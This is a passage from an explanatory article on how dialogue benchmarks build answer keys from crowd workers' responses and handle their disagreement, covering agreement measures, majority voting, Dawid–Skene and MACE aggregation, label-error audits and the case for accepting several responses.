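# Crowdsourced expected responses in dialogue benchmarks and how annotator disagreement is handled

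## What an expected response is and why crowd workers supply it

A dialogue benchmark is a standard test for systems that hold conversations, such as chatbots and voice assistants. It gives a system part of a conversation and compares what the system does next with what people say the response should be. Those people are often crowd workers, members of the public who do short paid tasks through an online platform, usually without specialist training. Workers often disagree, and researchers differ on how to handle this. Some hold that every test question has one correct response, which a vote among workers can find. Others would accept any of several responses, have systems match the full spread of answers, or keep the answers of different people and groups separate.

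### The parts of a benchmark

The *context* is the part of the conversation before the turn being tested. An *expected response* is what annotators say a system should reply, do or understand at that turn. An *annotator* is anyone who writes, selects or rates responses for the benchmark. An *item* is a context and a question about it. The *answer key* stores the expected response or responses for each item and the rule for scoring a system against them. *Aggregation* is the step of turning several annotators' answers to the same item into what the key stores, using a procedure chosen by the benchmark's designers.

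Designers can make items cheaply by cutting up existing conversations. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues did this in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019), using the test portion of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They cut each dialogue after every utterance except the last, kept what came before the cut as the context, and took the next utterance as the *reference response*, the human reply used as the standard of comparison. A thousand dialogues gave them 6,740 contexts.

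One of their examples is a call to an emergency line. The operator asks what the problem is, the caller reports a break-in, and the operator asks when it happened. The operator could also have asked "Was anything stolen?" or "Is anyone hurt or injured?", checked whether the intruder was still in the house, or promised to send someone right away. These are all good replies, but apart from the "was" in the first, they share no words with the recorded question, and none of them means the same thing. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, because a single context allows many valid responses and the original conversation records only one.

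Relying on one recorded reply does harm when systems are scored by their resemblance to it. For years dialogue researchers borrowed scoring rules from machine translation, such as BLEU, which counts the runs of consecutive words (usually up to four) that an output shares with the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply rejects the idea in favor of something active, while a system's reply welcomes it and mentions a new film about Turing. The system's reply is reasonable but has a BLEU score of 0. On Twitter conversations, the best-performing version of BLEU had a rank correlation of about 0.36 with human ratings; on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure tested had a significant correlation. Two randomly chosen halves of the human judges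 correlated at about 0.95. Those results concern the systems of 2016, but the problem comes from comparing replies with a single reference, whatever the system. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes a substantial false-negative rate, in which good replies lose marks for not resembling the stored one. Gupta and colleagues point out that a single reference may also favor bland replies such as "I don't know", because these consist of common words.

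More references help only up to a point. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) considered it infeasible to collect enough replies to cover everything a person might reasonably say. They described a turn toward measures that need no references and have a trained model rate the reply directly. A designer can also ask a narrower question, such as whether a speaker meant yes or no, which has only a handful of possible answers and is simple to score.

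Crowd workers therefore do different work for different benchmarks. Some write responses. Gupta and colleagues, for example, showed workers a context and asked each for four different follow-up replies. Others choose among candidate responses or rate them. To check the replies it had collected, the same team showed other workers a context with three candidates in random order (the original reply, a newly written one and an irrelevant distractor) and asked them to rate how appropriate each was from 1 to 5. The team used the distractor to catch careless raters, who tended to give it high marks. Other workers read an exchange and say what a speaker meant.

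Disagreement means something different in each of these jobs. Two workers who write different replies to the emergency call have not contradicted each other, since each might accept the other's reply. But if one worker reads "It's supposed to rain" as a no and another reads it as a maybe, they cannot both match an answer key that stores one meaning.

### Why a crowd

The case for crowd annotation in language research goes back to Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. Expert annotation of large text collections was slow and expensive, so they tested whether strangers on the web could replace it. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace launched in 2005 where anyone with an account could post small tasks for a small payment. Their five tasks were rating the emotions in news headlines, judging how similar two words are, deciding whether one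 sentence follows from another, putting events in order, and picking the right sense of the word "president". Ten workers answered every item, and their answers could be compared with those experts had already given for the same items.

Snow and colleagues bought 21,690 answers for $25.82. Workers completed a batch of 300 word-similarity ratings less than 11 minutes after it was posted. On the emotion ratings, the average of four workers was generally as good as one expert, but two workers were enough for anger and even ten fell short for fear. On 177 items that asked for the meaning of "president", the workers' majority differed from the expert answer once, by nine votes to one. The expert answer was wrong in that case because it labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

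All five of Snow and colleagues' tasks called for a multiple-choice or numeric answer, and none involved choosing the next turn in a conversation. Snow and colleagues could also judge the crowd's answers to be good because they had expert answers to check them against. The next turn in a casual chat has no such independent standard, so the reasons for using a crowd need to be reexamined.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use crowd workers. Mehri and colleagues observe that professional annotators are expensive and their work does not scale, so researchers resort to crowd workers. Crowd work is cheap largely because the workers are paid little. Snow and colleagues offered two cents for a set of thirty similarity ratings. Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was typically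 underpaid, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. A benchmark budget that assumes such rates is therefore a weak guide to what the same judgments would cost at a decent wage.

Crowdsourcing is fast because many people work at once for a fixed sum per task, but a fixed sum also rewards haste. Gupta and colleagues threw out replies from workers who consistently wrote very little or finished very quickly. Ji and colleagues had each worker chat with six systems and rate them. They rigged one of the six to produce random and garbled replies, and kept only the workers who reliably rated it lower than the others. Between 56% and 70% of workers passed, depending on the run. The remaining workers' scores for the systems correlated at 0.969 between two separate runs. A good filter can evidently make crowd data reliable, though it may exclude a large share of the workers.

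A crowd also supplies many judgments per item, so one person's mistake does not decide the answer. This works only if workers make their mistakes independently. Snow and colleagues had already noticed that a small number of workers did a large portion of each task, which gives those few people's habits a lot of weight. More recently, *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, cites a 2023 analysis in which 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to do their tasks. If several workers give an item to the same model, their answers may not be independent. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026, but the same doubt applies to any platform where workers answer unobserved. When a remark has two fair readings, extra votes measure the split more precisely but do not resolve it.

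The remaining reason for using crowd workers is specific to conversation. Any fluent speaker can judge how a friend would take "I've had worse weeks," and an expert probably knows no more about it than the friend does. For ordinary talk, then, ordinary speakers are more than a cheap substitute for specialists. Their authority is limited, though, when a conversation depends on special training or local custom. A dispatcher on an emergency line follows procedures that most crowd workers have never seen, and a polite refusal in one country may pass for a maybe in another.

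### Circa: a dataset of indirect answers

Circa, a set of 34,268 very short English dialogues from Google Research, relies especially clearly on ordinary speakers. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) introduced the dataset to help systems understand people who answer a yes/no question without saying yes or no.

The researchers wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as two colleagues leaving work on a Friday, or a friend who is thinking of buying a flat in New York. A hundred crowd workers then each wrote five yes/no questions per scenario. The researchers asked for five because people tended to write the obvious questions first and the more interesting ones later. They then sampled about 350 distinct questions for each scenario.

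A second group of workers answered them, ten different people to a question. The instructions told them to avoid "yes", "no" and similar words such as "yeah", and to give an answer from which a friend could still infer what they meant. It did not have to be their real opinion. Nobody assigned them a meaning to convey, and this was a considered choice: Louis and colleagues expected that assigned meanings would produce an unrealistically even mix, and perhaps worse answers, as when a meat-eater has to pose as a vegetarian. The replies were varied, and 83% of them occur only once in the collection. Asked "Want to get some dinner together?", one worker wrote "Dinner would be lovely", another "I have already eaten recently", and a third supplied the line that became the paper's title. (More recently, *Understand the Implication* (2025) reused Circa's questions but replaced these writers with a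 language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which generated five indirect answers to each.)

A third group supplied the interpretations, five per exchange. Strictly speaking they did not say what the answerer meant. They judged how the person who had asked the question would take the answer. The format was a *forced choice*, in which an annotator must pick exactly one option, and there were eight:

- yes
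- probably yes, or sometimes yes
- yes, subject to some conditions
- no
- probably no
- in the middle, neither yes nor no
- not sure how the asker will interpret the answer
- other

Before they began, all of these workers answered eight practice questions and then saw the correct answers with explanations. In one question, a colleague asks whether your department is busy this time of year and you reply, "Just as busy as the rest of the year." The correct answer was "in the middle", because the asker may not know how busy the department normally is. A worker might well have answered differently before reading the explanation, so Circa's interpretations reflect some coaching as well as native intuition. Workers spent an average of 23 seconds on each exchange, or roughly 1,100 hours for five readings of the whole collection.

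Louis and colleagues then reduced the five interpretations of each item to a *gold label*, the single answer that the benchmark treats as correct. An option became the gold label if at least three of the five workers chose it. They applied this rule under a strict scheme, which keeps all eight options separate, and a relaxed scheme, which merges "probably yes" into "yes", "probably no" into "no", and "not sure" into "in the middle" because workers commonly confused these.

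| Workers who chose the same label | Strict labels | Relaxed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 49.1% | 71.0% |
| Four | 23.8% | 17.2% |
| Three | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| No majority | 8.0% | 2.2% |

The gold label leaves out most of the information in this table. The answer key does not distinguish an exchange on which workers split three to two from one on which all five agreed, and it omits exchanges without a majority. In their experiments with strict labels, Louis and colleagues excluded those exchanges and the ones labeled "not sure" or "other", which together made up 3,310 exchanges, nearly a tenth of the collection. Most of these had no majority among the five workers, so the test is somewhat easier than the conversations it came from.

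The choice of scheme also affects individual items. In one exchange, the question "Have you ever bought a romance novel?" gets the answer "I prefer to read horror books." The strict label is "probably no", which seems right, since a horror reader may have bought a romance once. The relaxed label is "no". A system that classifies the reply as a definite "no" is therefore marked wrong under the strict scheme and right under the relaxed one, even though both labels come from the same five workers' annotations.

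### Measuring agreement

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often annotators give the same answer. Raw percentages can be misleading because when one answer is much more common than the rest, even careless annotators will agree fairly often. Artstein gives an extreme example from the annotation of scientific text, in which the phenomenon being annotated covered about 200 of over 19,000 words. If two annotators each marked 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text.

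The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, the standard coefficient for two annotators, is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed proportion of items on which they agree and Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Suppose two annotators judge 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 80, so that Po = 0.80. Each says "acceptable" 70% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "acceptable" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the replies and both would say "unacceptable" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes Pe = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The annotators have covered roughly half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, a good deal less than "80%" suggests. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means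 no better than chance; in Artstein's example it comes out very slightly below zero.

For Circa, which had five workers label each exchange, Louis and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups. The same judgments gave a kappa of 0.61 with the strict labels and 0.76 with the relaxed ones. Agreement depends on how finely the question divides the possible answers as well as on the workers, so a kappa value means little without the list of options.

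Experts also disagree about indirect answers. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, labeled 438 question-and-answer pairs from film and television subtitles, using six labels derived from Circa's. Two expert annotators reached a kappa of only 0.53 on a sample of 100, which rose to 0.70 when only clear yes and no labels were compared. Because the texts and labels differ from Circa's, these results cannot be used to compare experts with crowd workers, but they suggest that careless work does not explain all disagreement about indirect answers.

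Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of annotators, to items that some of them skipped, and to scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Weighting disagreements by size is useful for data like Circa's, because "yes" against "probably yes" is a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no", and ordinary kappa treats them the same. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, but concede that weighting makes the value even harder to interpret.

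### The dinner booking

An invented item similar to those in Circa will provide common data for comparing scoring rules. An assistant that manages a group's reservations asks a user, "Shall I add you to tonight's dinner booking?" The user says, "I have an early start tomorrow." Ten crowd workers read this exchange, and each chooses whether the assistant should leave the user off the booking, ask again, or add the user.

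Six of the ten workers would leave the user off, presumably because they take the remark as a polite refusal. Three would ask again, since someone with an early start may still want to eat. One would add the user, perhaps taking the remark as a warning about having to leave early. Of the 45 possible pairs of workers, 18 (40%) agree.

Two systems take the test repeatedly. System X leaves the user off every time. System Y varies from run to run.

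| Next step | Workers (of 10) | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user off | 6 | 100% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Ask again | 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Add the user | 1 | 0% | 10% |

X always does what six of the ten workers wanted and never what the other four wanted. Y reproduces the workers' split exactly, so in one run out of ten it books a dinner for someone whom six of the workers would have left at home. Which of them should score higher depends on what the answer key contains.

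## The view that each item has one correct response

The simplest answer key for the dinner booking stores one gold label. Six of the ten workers would leave the user off, so a majority vote makes that the correct response. A system's score is the share of runs in which it leaves the user off. System X scores 1.0 and System Y scores 0.6. Y gets no credit for reproducing the workers' split because the key does not record it.

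Researchers who build answer keys with one correct response per item know that crowd workers disagree. They think most disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and that a benchmark's designers should remove it before testing any models.

### The case for a fixed target

The case for one correct response rests partly on the purpose of a benchmark. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task, which requires reliably correct labels on the test items. They attribute unreliable labels to careless workers, instructions that leave the right label unclear, and reasonable differences in how people interpret the text. They think collecting several labels per item largely fixes careless mistakes, and planning and pilot work largely fix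 unclear instructions.

Some disagreements between annotators are reasonable. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich." Most American English speakers would say no, but pedants and regulators have argued for yes. The simplest remedy Bowman and Dahl offer is to find such items and discard them before release. They also allow for answer keys with several answers or a distribution of answers, which requires many more judgments per item. Keeping a disputed item under a single label distorts comparisons between models and people. A model trained on similar items can learn which answer most annotators usually choose, whereas a person reports only their own reading. The model may then outscore every individual without understanding the text any better.

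Another argument for a single correct response is that a system has to act. The dinner assistant must add the user, leave the user off or ask again, and it cannot combine these. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent helps a simulated customer, and the scoring includes checks on the final state of a database and on whether the agent took the required actions. If an airline's policy forbids a refund, annotators' opinions about how to treat the customer hardly matter. Fixed targets are still hard to write, though. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, the original tau-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no determinate correct outcome, even after revision. The need to act also doesn't establish that only one response is correct, because a system must settle on one action in each run even when another would be just as acceptable.

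The best empirical support for this view comes from disagreement caused by careless annotators. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 400 short texts were factually consistent with their sources, with three workers judging each text. The workers had to explain each answer, and the researchers threw out clearly invalid work. Agreement among the remaining workers was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). The team had deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications, so this result represents the low end of crowd work. Still, a benchmark designer who treated those answers as legitimate differences of opinion would mostly be recording noise.

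### Applying a rule or recording beliefs

Clear instructions can remove much of the disagreement between annotators, if the designer wants that. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which all annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from *descriptive* annotation, in which annotators report their own beliefs. Neither is better in general. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over what counts as hateful wants descriptive ones.

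To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

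Asking annotators to apply criteria improved agreement only when the criteria were detailed. Those given the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the group asked for its feelings.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow a rule, but it doesn't measure whether the rule is good. Suppose the designers of the dinner item told workers never to change a booking without a clear yes or no. Most of the ten would presumably switch to "ask again," and X would then score 0 and Y 0.3. Everyone would still understand "I have an early start tomorrow" the same way, but the single correct response would now come from the designers' policy.

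Such a policy may be right for an assistant that handles bookings, and anyone can read the guidelines and object. But Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines never cover every case, that annotators then use personal judgment anyway, and that choosing which belief to encode can shut out people who had no part in the choice. They are more critical of datasets whose designers never choose an approach. These end up in an "undesirable middle ground", neither a usable survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of one. Circa, whose workers were coached, partly fits this description.

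One practical weakness of guidelines is that a finished label rarely shows which rule the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing each label with the guidelines the annotator relied on. A designer could then tell whether two annotators applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

### Screening, voting and adjudication

Designers who want one answer per item usually begin by screening workers. They can require a record of accepted work, set a qualification test, or include *attention checks*, which are items whose answer is obvious to anyone who reads them. The irrelevant distractors and the rigged chatbot described earlier were attention checks. These checks work because the designer knows the right answer independently of the crowd.

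Screening annotators by agreement is riskier. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, whatever the quality of that person's work. There is also no natural stopping point, so a designer could keep removing annotators until only one remained.

The next tool is the *majority vote*, which stores whichever answer most annotators chose. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes/no item, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a tricky item lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, and voting makes a common misreading look more authoritative than it did in any one annotator. Spam can also spoil a vote. Hovy and colleagues observe that a common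 way to earn money quickly is to choose the first option every time, and several people doing so can outvote the honest workers.

In *adjudication*, someone with more time or knowledge decides the disputed items, or the annotators discuss them. In a study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts, who also co-wrote the paper, independently labeled 222 examples and agreed on 75.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.486. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851. Some of the original disagreements were presumably slips that one expert recognized once the other pointed them out. But the higher figure measures agreement between people who had just tried to agree, so it is weaker evidence that another pair would choose the same labels.

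### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting gives every annotator equal weight. USC/ISI's *Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation*, the web page for a widely used aggregation program, gives the example of ten annotators who split five to five between yes and no. Voting can only break this tie at random. The tie is easy to break if one annotator who answered yes is known to be an expert and one who answered no is known to always pick no, but this is hard to find out without already knowing the correct answers.

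Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the problem for patient records, where a measurement may be wrong and nobody has the true value to check it against. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer they might give for each possible true label. Given the true label, annotators answer independently of one another. The algorithm then estimates the labels and the tables in turn:

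1. Begin with the votes. If three of five annotators answered "no" to an item, give "no" a starting probability of 0.6.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were known and fill in the error tables. To find how often an annotator answers "yes" when the truth is "no," add up the probability of "no" over the items where that annotator answered "yes," and divide by the total probability of "no" over all the items they labeled. Estimate how common each true label is by averaging its probability over all items.
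3. Hold the tables fixed and recompute the labels. For each possible label of an item, multiply how common that label is by the probability, taken from the tables, of every answer the annotators gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then store the most probable label.

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whichever label is true. The better annotator answers "no" and the other two answer "yes." If the truth is "no," the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is "yes," it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With "yes" and "no" equally common beforehand,

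P(no) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

and the answer key stores "no," against the majority. It would take six annotators of the weaker kind, all answering "yes," to outweigh the one good annotator.

An error table records how an annotator tends to err as well as how often, so the model can still learn from someone who habitually picks "probably yes" where others pick "yes". *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the algorithm for an AI labeling system, notes that each round is guaranteed to make the observed answers more probable under the model and that the process converges. However, it may not converge on the best solution, and the result depends on the starting point. The method is still in general use, and *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes it as a classic way to combine labels from several sources.

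With eight possible labels, as in Circa, each annotator's error table contains 56 independent numbers, far too many to estimate from a worker who labeled a few dozen items. MACE, the program behind the five-to-five example, uses a simpler model. Hovy and colleagues assume that an annotator is either trying or spamming on each item. An annotator who is trying always gives the true label, while one who is spamming picks labels with fixed personal probabilities, regardless of the item, and is right only by chance. MACE estimates those probabilities and one *competence score* per annotator, the probability that the person is trying, for a total of eight independent numbers per person. Because it assumes that anyone who is trying gives the true label, MACE cannot represent a conscientious annotator with a consistent bias.

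Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on the labels that Snow's team had collected and could check against expert answers. It recovered 93% of the expert answers on whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority vote. On the order of events, the figures were 94% and 93%, and on word senses both methods reached 99%. The gains were modest because most of the workers were good. MACE had a larger advantage in identifying the good workers. The competence scores from its best version correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, while average Cohen's kappa correlated at between 0.13 and 0.80.

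Later methods also account for each item's difficulty, so missing an easy item counts against an annotator more than missing a hard one. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The models with item difficulty performed more consistently than most of the older methods, but were not the best on every dataset. A designer therefore cannot assume that an aggregation method with a good reputation will beat a plain vote.

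*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) applies such methods to real dialogue. Its corpus contains 65 conversations from a video series in which an expert explains a topic, such as blockchain, to a child, a teenager, two students and a colleague. Five freelancers, hired through Upwork at about $13 an hour, each labeled all 1,550 turns in three ways. When more than one label seemed appropriate, the annotator had to choose the best fit.

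| What annotators labeled | Options | Fleiss' kappa | MACE competence, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the turn relates to the main topic | 4 | 0.35 | 0.30–0.76 |
| Dialogue act, such as a check question | 10 | 0.49 | 0.58–0.82 |
| Explanation move, such as testing prior knowledge | 10 | 0.43 | 0.45–0.85 |

Wachsmuth and Alshomary concluded that all five annotators had done a reasonable job, and used MACE to reduce their five answers to one label per turn for each question. Under MACE's model, though, a competence of 0.30 means that the annotator ignored the content on 70% of turns. That is hard to believe of a freelancer with a success rate of at least 90% on the platform, especially since the lowest scores for the other two questions were much higher. More likely, the annotator drew the line between a "subtopic" and a "related topic" in a different place from the others, which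 MACE cannot distinguish from spam.

### Wrong labels in existing benchmarks

If each item has one correct answer, a stored answer can be wrong, and recent audits have found many wrong ones. Nahum and colleagues examined four datasets for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source, including BEGIN, which consists of dialogue replies. An ensemble of four language models, each run with four prompts, labeled 160 test examples from each dataset. Where the ensemble disagreed with the stored label, two experts chose the correct label without seeing either answer. They found errors in 21.2% of the sampled BEGIN labels, 16.9% of those for summaries, 8.1% for fact verification and 6.2% for paraphrases. For example, the BEGIN reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent, although its source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

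Correcting the labels changed the systems' ranking. GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine, and its ROC AUC, a measure of how well it separated consistent from inconsistent texts, rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had trained on further examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, perhaps because it had learned some of the datasets' labeling errors. These models are now old, and part of the gain comes from the study's design. Experts reviewed only the labels that language models had disagreed with, so a correction could raise the ensemble's score but never lower it. Where the models agreed with a wrong label, the error remained. The error rates are therefore more reliable than the improvement in scores, since any missed errors would make the true rate higher than the reported one.

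Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, set out to build "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a perfect score is possible. They gave questions from fifteen established benchmarks to several leading models and manually inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the stored answer if that was the only problem, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. The remaining errors were real, and almost every model of early 2025 still made simple mistakes. Cleaning up the benchmarks exposed important failures that bad labels had hidden, which is strong support for fixed answer keys in arithmetic.

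The corrections themselves are harder to reconcile with the one-answer view. Excluding a set of questions about images, Vendrow and colleagues began with 3,062 questions. They removed 310 as flawed and corrected the labels of 26, a ratio of about twelve to one. In the reading-comprehension sets, they found problems with up to 30% of examples, largely because the questions were too open-ended for every acceptable answer to be listed. Casual conversation is even more open-ended.

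More recent audits find a similar mixture. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including several that ask which of two or more chatbot responses is better. Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones on a sound item, so the key is suspect when they match it less often. According to reference judgments by GPT-5.4, itself a language model, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled. Hand inspection traced the problems to mechanical labeling rules, errors copied from older datasets, and items with no defensible single answer.

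Audits of voice-assistant benchmarks have also found errors in answer keys. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports 221 wrong answers among 4,308 English questions, or 5.1%. One set of 1,000 web questions accounted for 134 of them, mostly because acceptable answers were underspecified or went out of date, while a set of 1,000 reasoning problems had one. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found errors even in tasks where a written policy decides the answer. Some of those errors occurred both when the reference answers were generated and when they were replayed, so running the solution again could not expose them.

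A high score can be a bad sign when some of a benchmark's labels are wrong. About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, are wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) points out that a model that scores 98.8% on it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. That model may have been trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

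Removing ambiguous items is reasonable for arithmetic, where ambiguity is a defect in the question, but in a test of indirect answers it may remove what the test is meant to measure. Bowman and Dahl suggest instead writing items with one debatable option and several plainly wrong ones. The dinner item could offer "leave the user off" and "cancel the whole group's dinner." Any competent system would pass, but the item would no longer test whether the system should ask again. The platinum procedure also misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to give the answer in the key, as its designers acknowledge. A remark that people interpret differently would then stay in the benchmark as a clear case.

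### When a minority is consistent

Reliability models have a deeper problem, because they estimate each annotator's competence from the same answers they are meant to correct. Suppose ten annotators label 200 items like the dinner booking. On 100 of these the user hints, and seven annotators always answer "leave the user off" while three always answer "ask again." On the other 100, all ten answer "ask again." Dawid–Skene starts by giving "leave the user off" a probability of 0.7 on each hint. In the error tables it then estimates, the three cautious annotators answer "ask again" whatever the truth is, so their votes carry no information. The other seven each appear to answer "leave the user off" every time it is true and only 23% of the time when it is false. Combining their votes raises the probability on each hint from 0.7 to more than 0.9999 in a single round.

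The data did not justify that confidence. The algorithm counted seven people who shared a habit of interpretation as seven independent sources of evidence, and it treated the other habit as error because the model assumes that each item has one correct response. The result is correct if the other three annotators failed to read the hints, but if they thought that an assistant should not guess, the algorithm marked them wrong on 100 items for a sensible view.

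In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this view on simulated data. They created 150 annotators, split them into groups of 80% and 20%, and gave the groups opposite true opinions on a varying share of 500 two-option items. Some annotators also answered at random part of the time. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE all recovered the larger group's opinions well. They got the smaller group's opinions wrong more often as the share of divisive items grew, which follows from the setup because one label cannot match two opposite opinions. More tellingly, MACE's competence scores correlated with the annotators' true reliability at only 0.58, while those from a model that allowed each group its own correct answer reached 0.81. Ivey and colleagues warn that such scores could lead a researcher to mistake good annotators for bad ones.

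How much this matters depends on the data. When the same team trained classifiers on real politeness ratings, accounting for groups improved predictions of how people would respond. On offensiveness ratings, it made no significant difference compared with majority vote or MACE.

Trusted answers from outside the crowd can help correct for carelessness. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset in advance and used it to set each annotator's initial error table, so that Dawid–Skene did not start from the crowd's consensus alone. A trusted answer is plausible when the question is whether a sound is present in a clip. But whoever supplies one for "I have an early start tomorrow" has to choose a reading of the remark, and annotators who read it differently will have more errors in their initial tables. To distinguish a careless annotator from one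 who consistently reads remarks differently, researchers need evidence beyond the labels, such as the reasons annotators give for their answers.

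## The view that several responses are acceptable

An annotator who disagrees with the majority may be careless, may read remarks differently, or may have given another right answer to a question that has more than one. Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018), in *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, define *acceptable variation* as the range of annotations for an item that meet the task's standard of quality. They concede that some items have only one acceptable response and that some annotations are bad work. On this view, when an item has several acceptable responses, the answer key should include them all, and a system that gives any of them is right.

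The clearest example comes from a medical dataset. Fifteen crowd workers read a sentence about fungi that may cause fungal infections and marked every relation they thought held between the two terms. Thirteen chose "causes" and one chose "associated with." Whatever causes an infection is also associated with it, so the second answer was correct, though less specific. A majority vote would discard that answer, and a reliability model such as MACE would treat it as evidence that the worker is unreliable.

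A popular answer can also be unacceptable. For a sentence about dietary riboflavin and riboflavin deficiency, three workers chose "causes," three chose "symptom" and one chose "prevents." Palomaki and colleagues accept "prevents," because eating enough of the vitamin prevents the deficiency, and think the two more popular answers may fall outside the acceptable range. In another dataset, six of ten workers who heard a recording of an electric beater wrongly described it as a drill, while two gave an acceptable answer, "machine."

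Someone therefore has to compare the answers with the standard. Palomaki and colleagues suggest an open-ended pilot, after which the designers sort the unexpected answers into acceptable and unacceptable and add the acceptable ones to the options. To screen workers without punishing variation, they also propose scattering "golden questions," which any attentive person should answer the same way, among the subjective items. If a worker answers those consistently, their disagreements with the crowd on other items are probably informative. This would have helped the three cautious annotators whose answers Dawid–Skene discounted, since they could have shown on clear items that their answers to disputed ones deserved trust.

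Reviewing every answer by hand is expensive, so a rough substitute is to accept any answer that at least two workers gave. For the dinner booking, the answer key then includes "leave the user off" (six workers) and "ask again" (three), but not "add the user" (one). System X still scores 1.0. System Y scores 0.9, up from 0.6 with a single gold label, because only the one run in ten that adds the user is now marked wrong.

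### Writing out several replies

In open conversation there are no options to count, so people have to write the acceptable replies. The 2019 study by Gupta and colleagues was the first large test of whether this improves scoring. For each DailyDialog context, the four new replies and the original one made five references. The score for a system's reply *y*, given a set of references *R*, is

score(y, R) = max over r in R of d(y, r)

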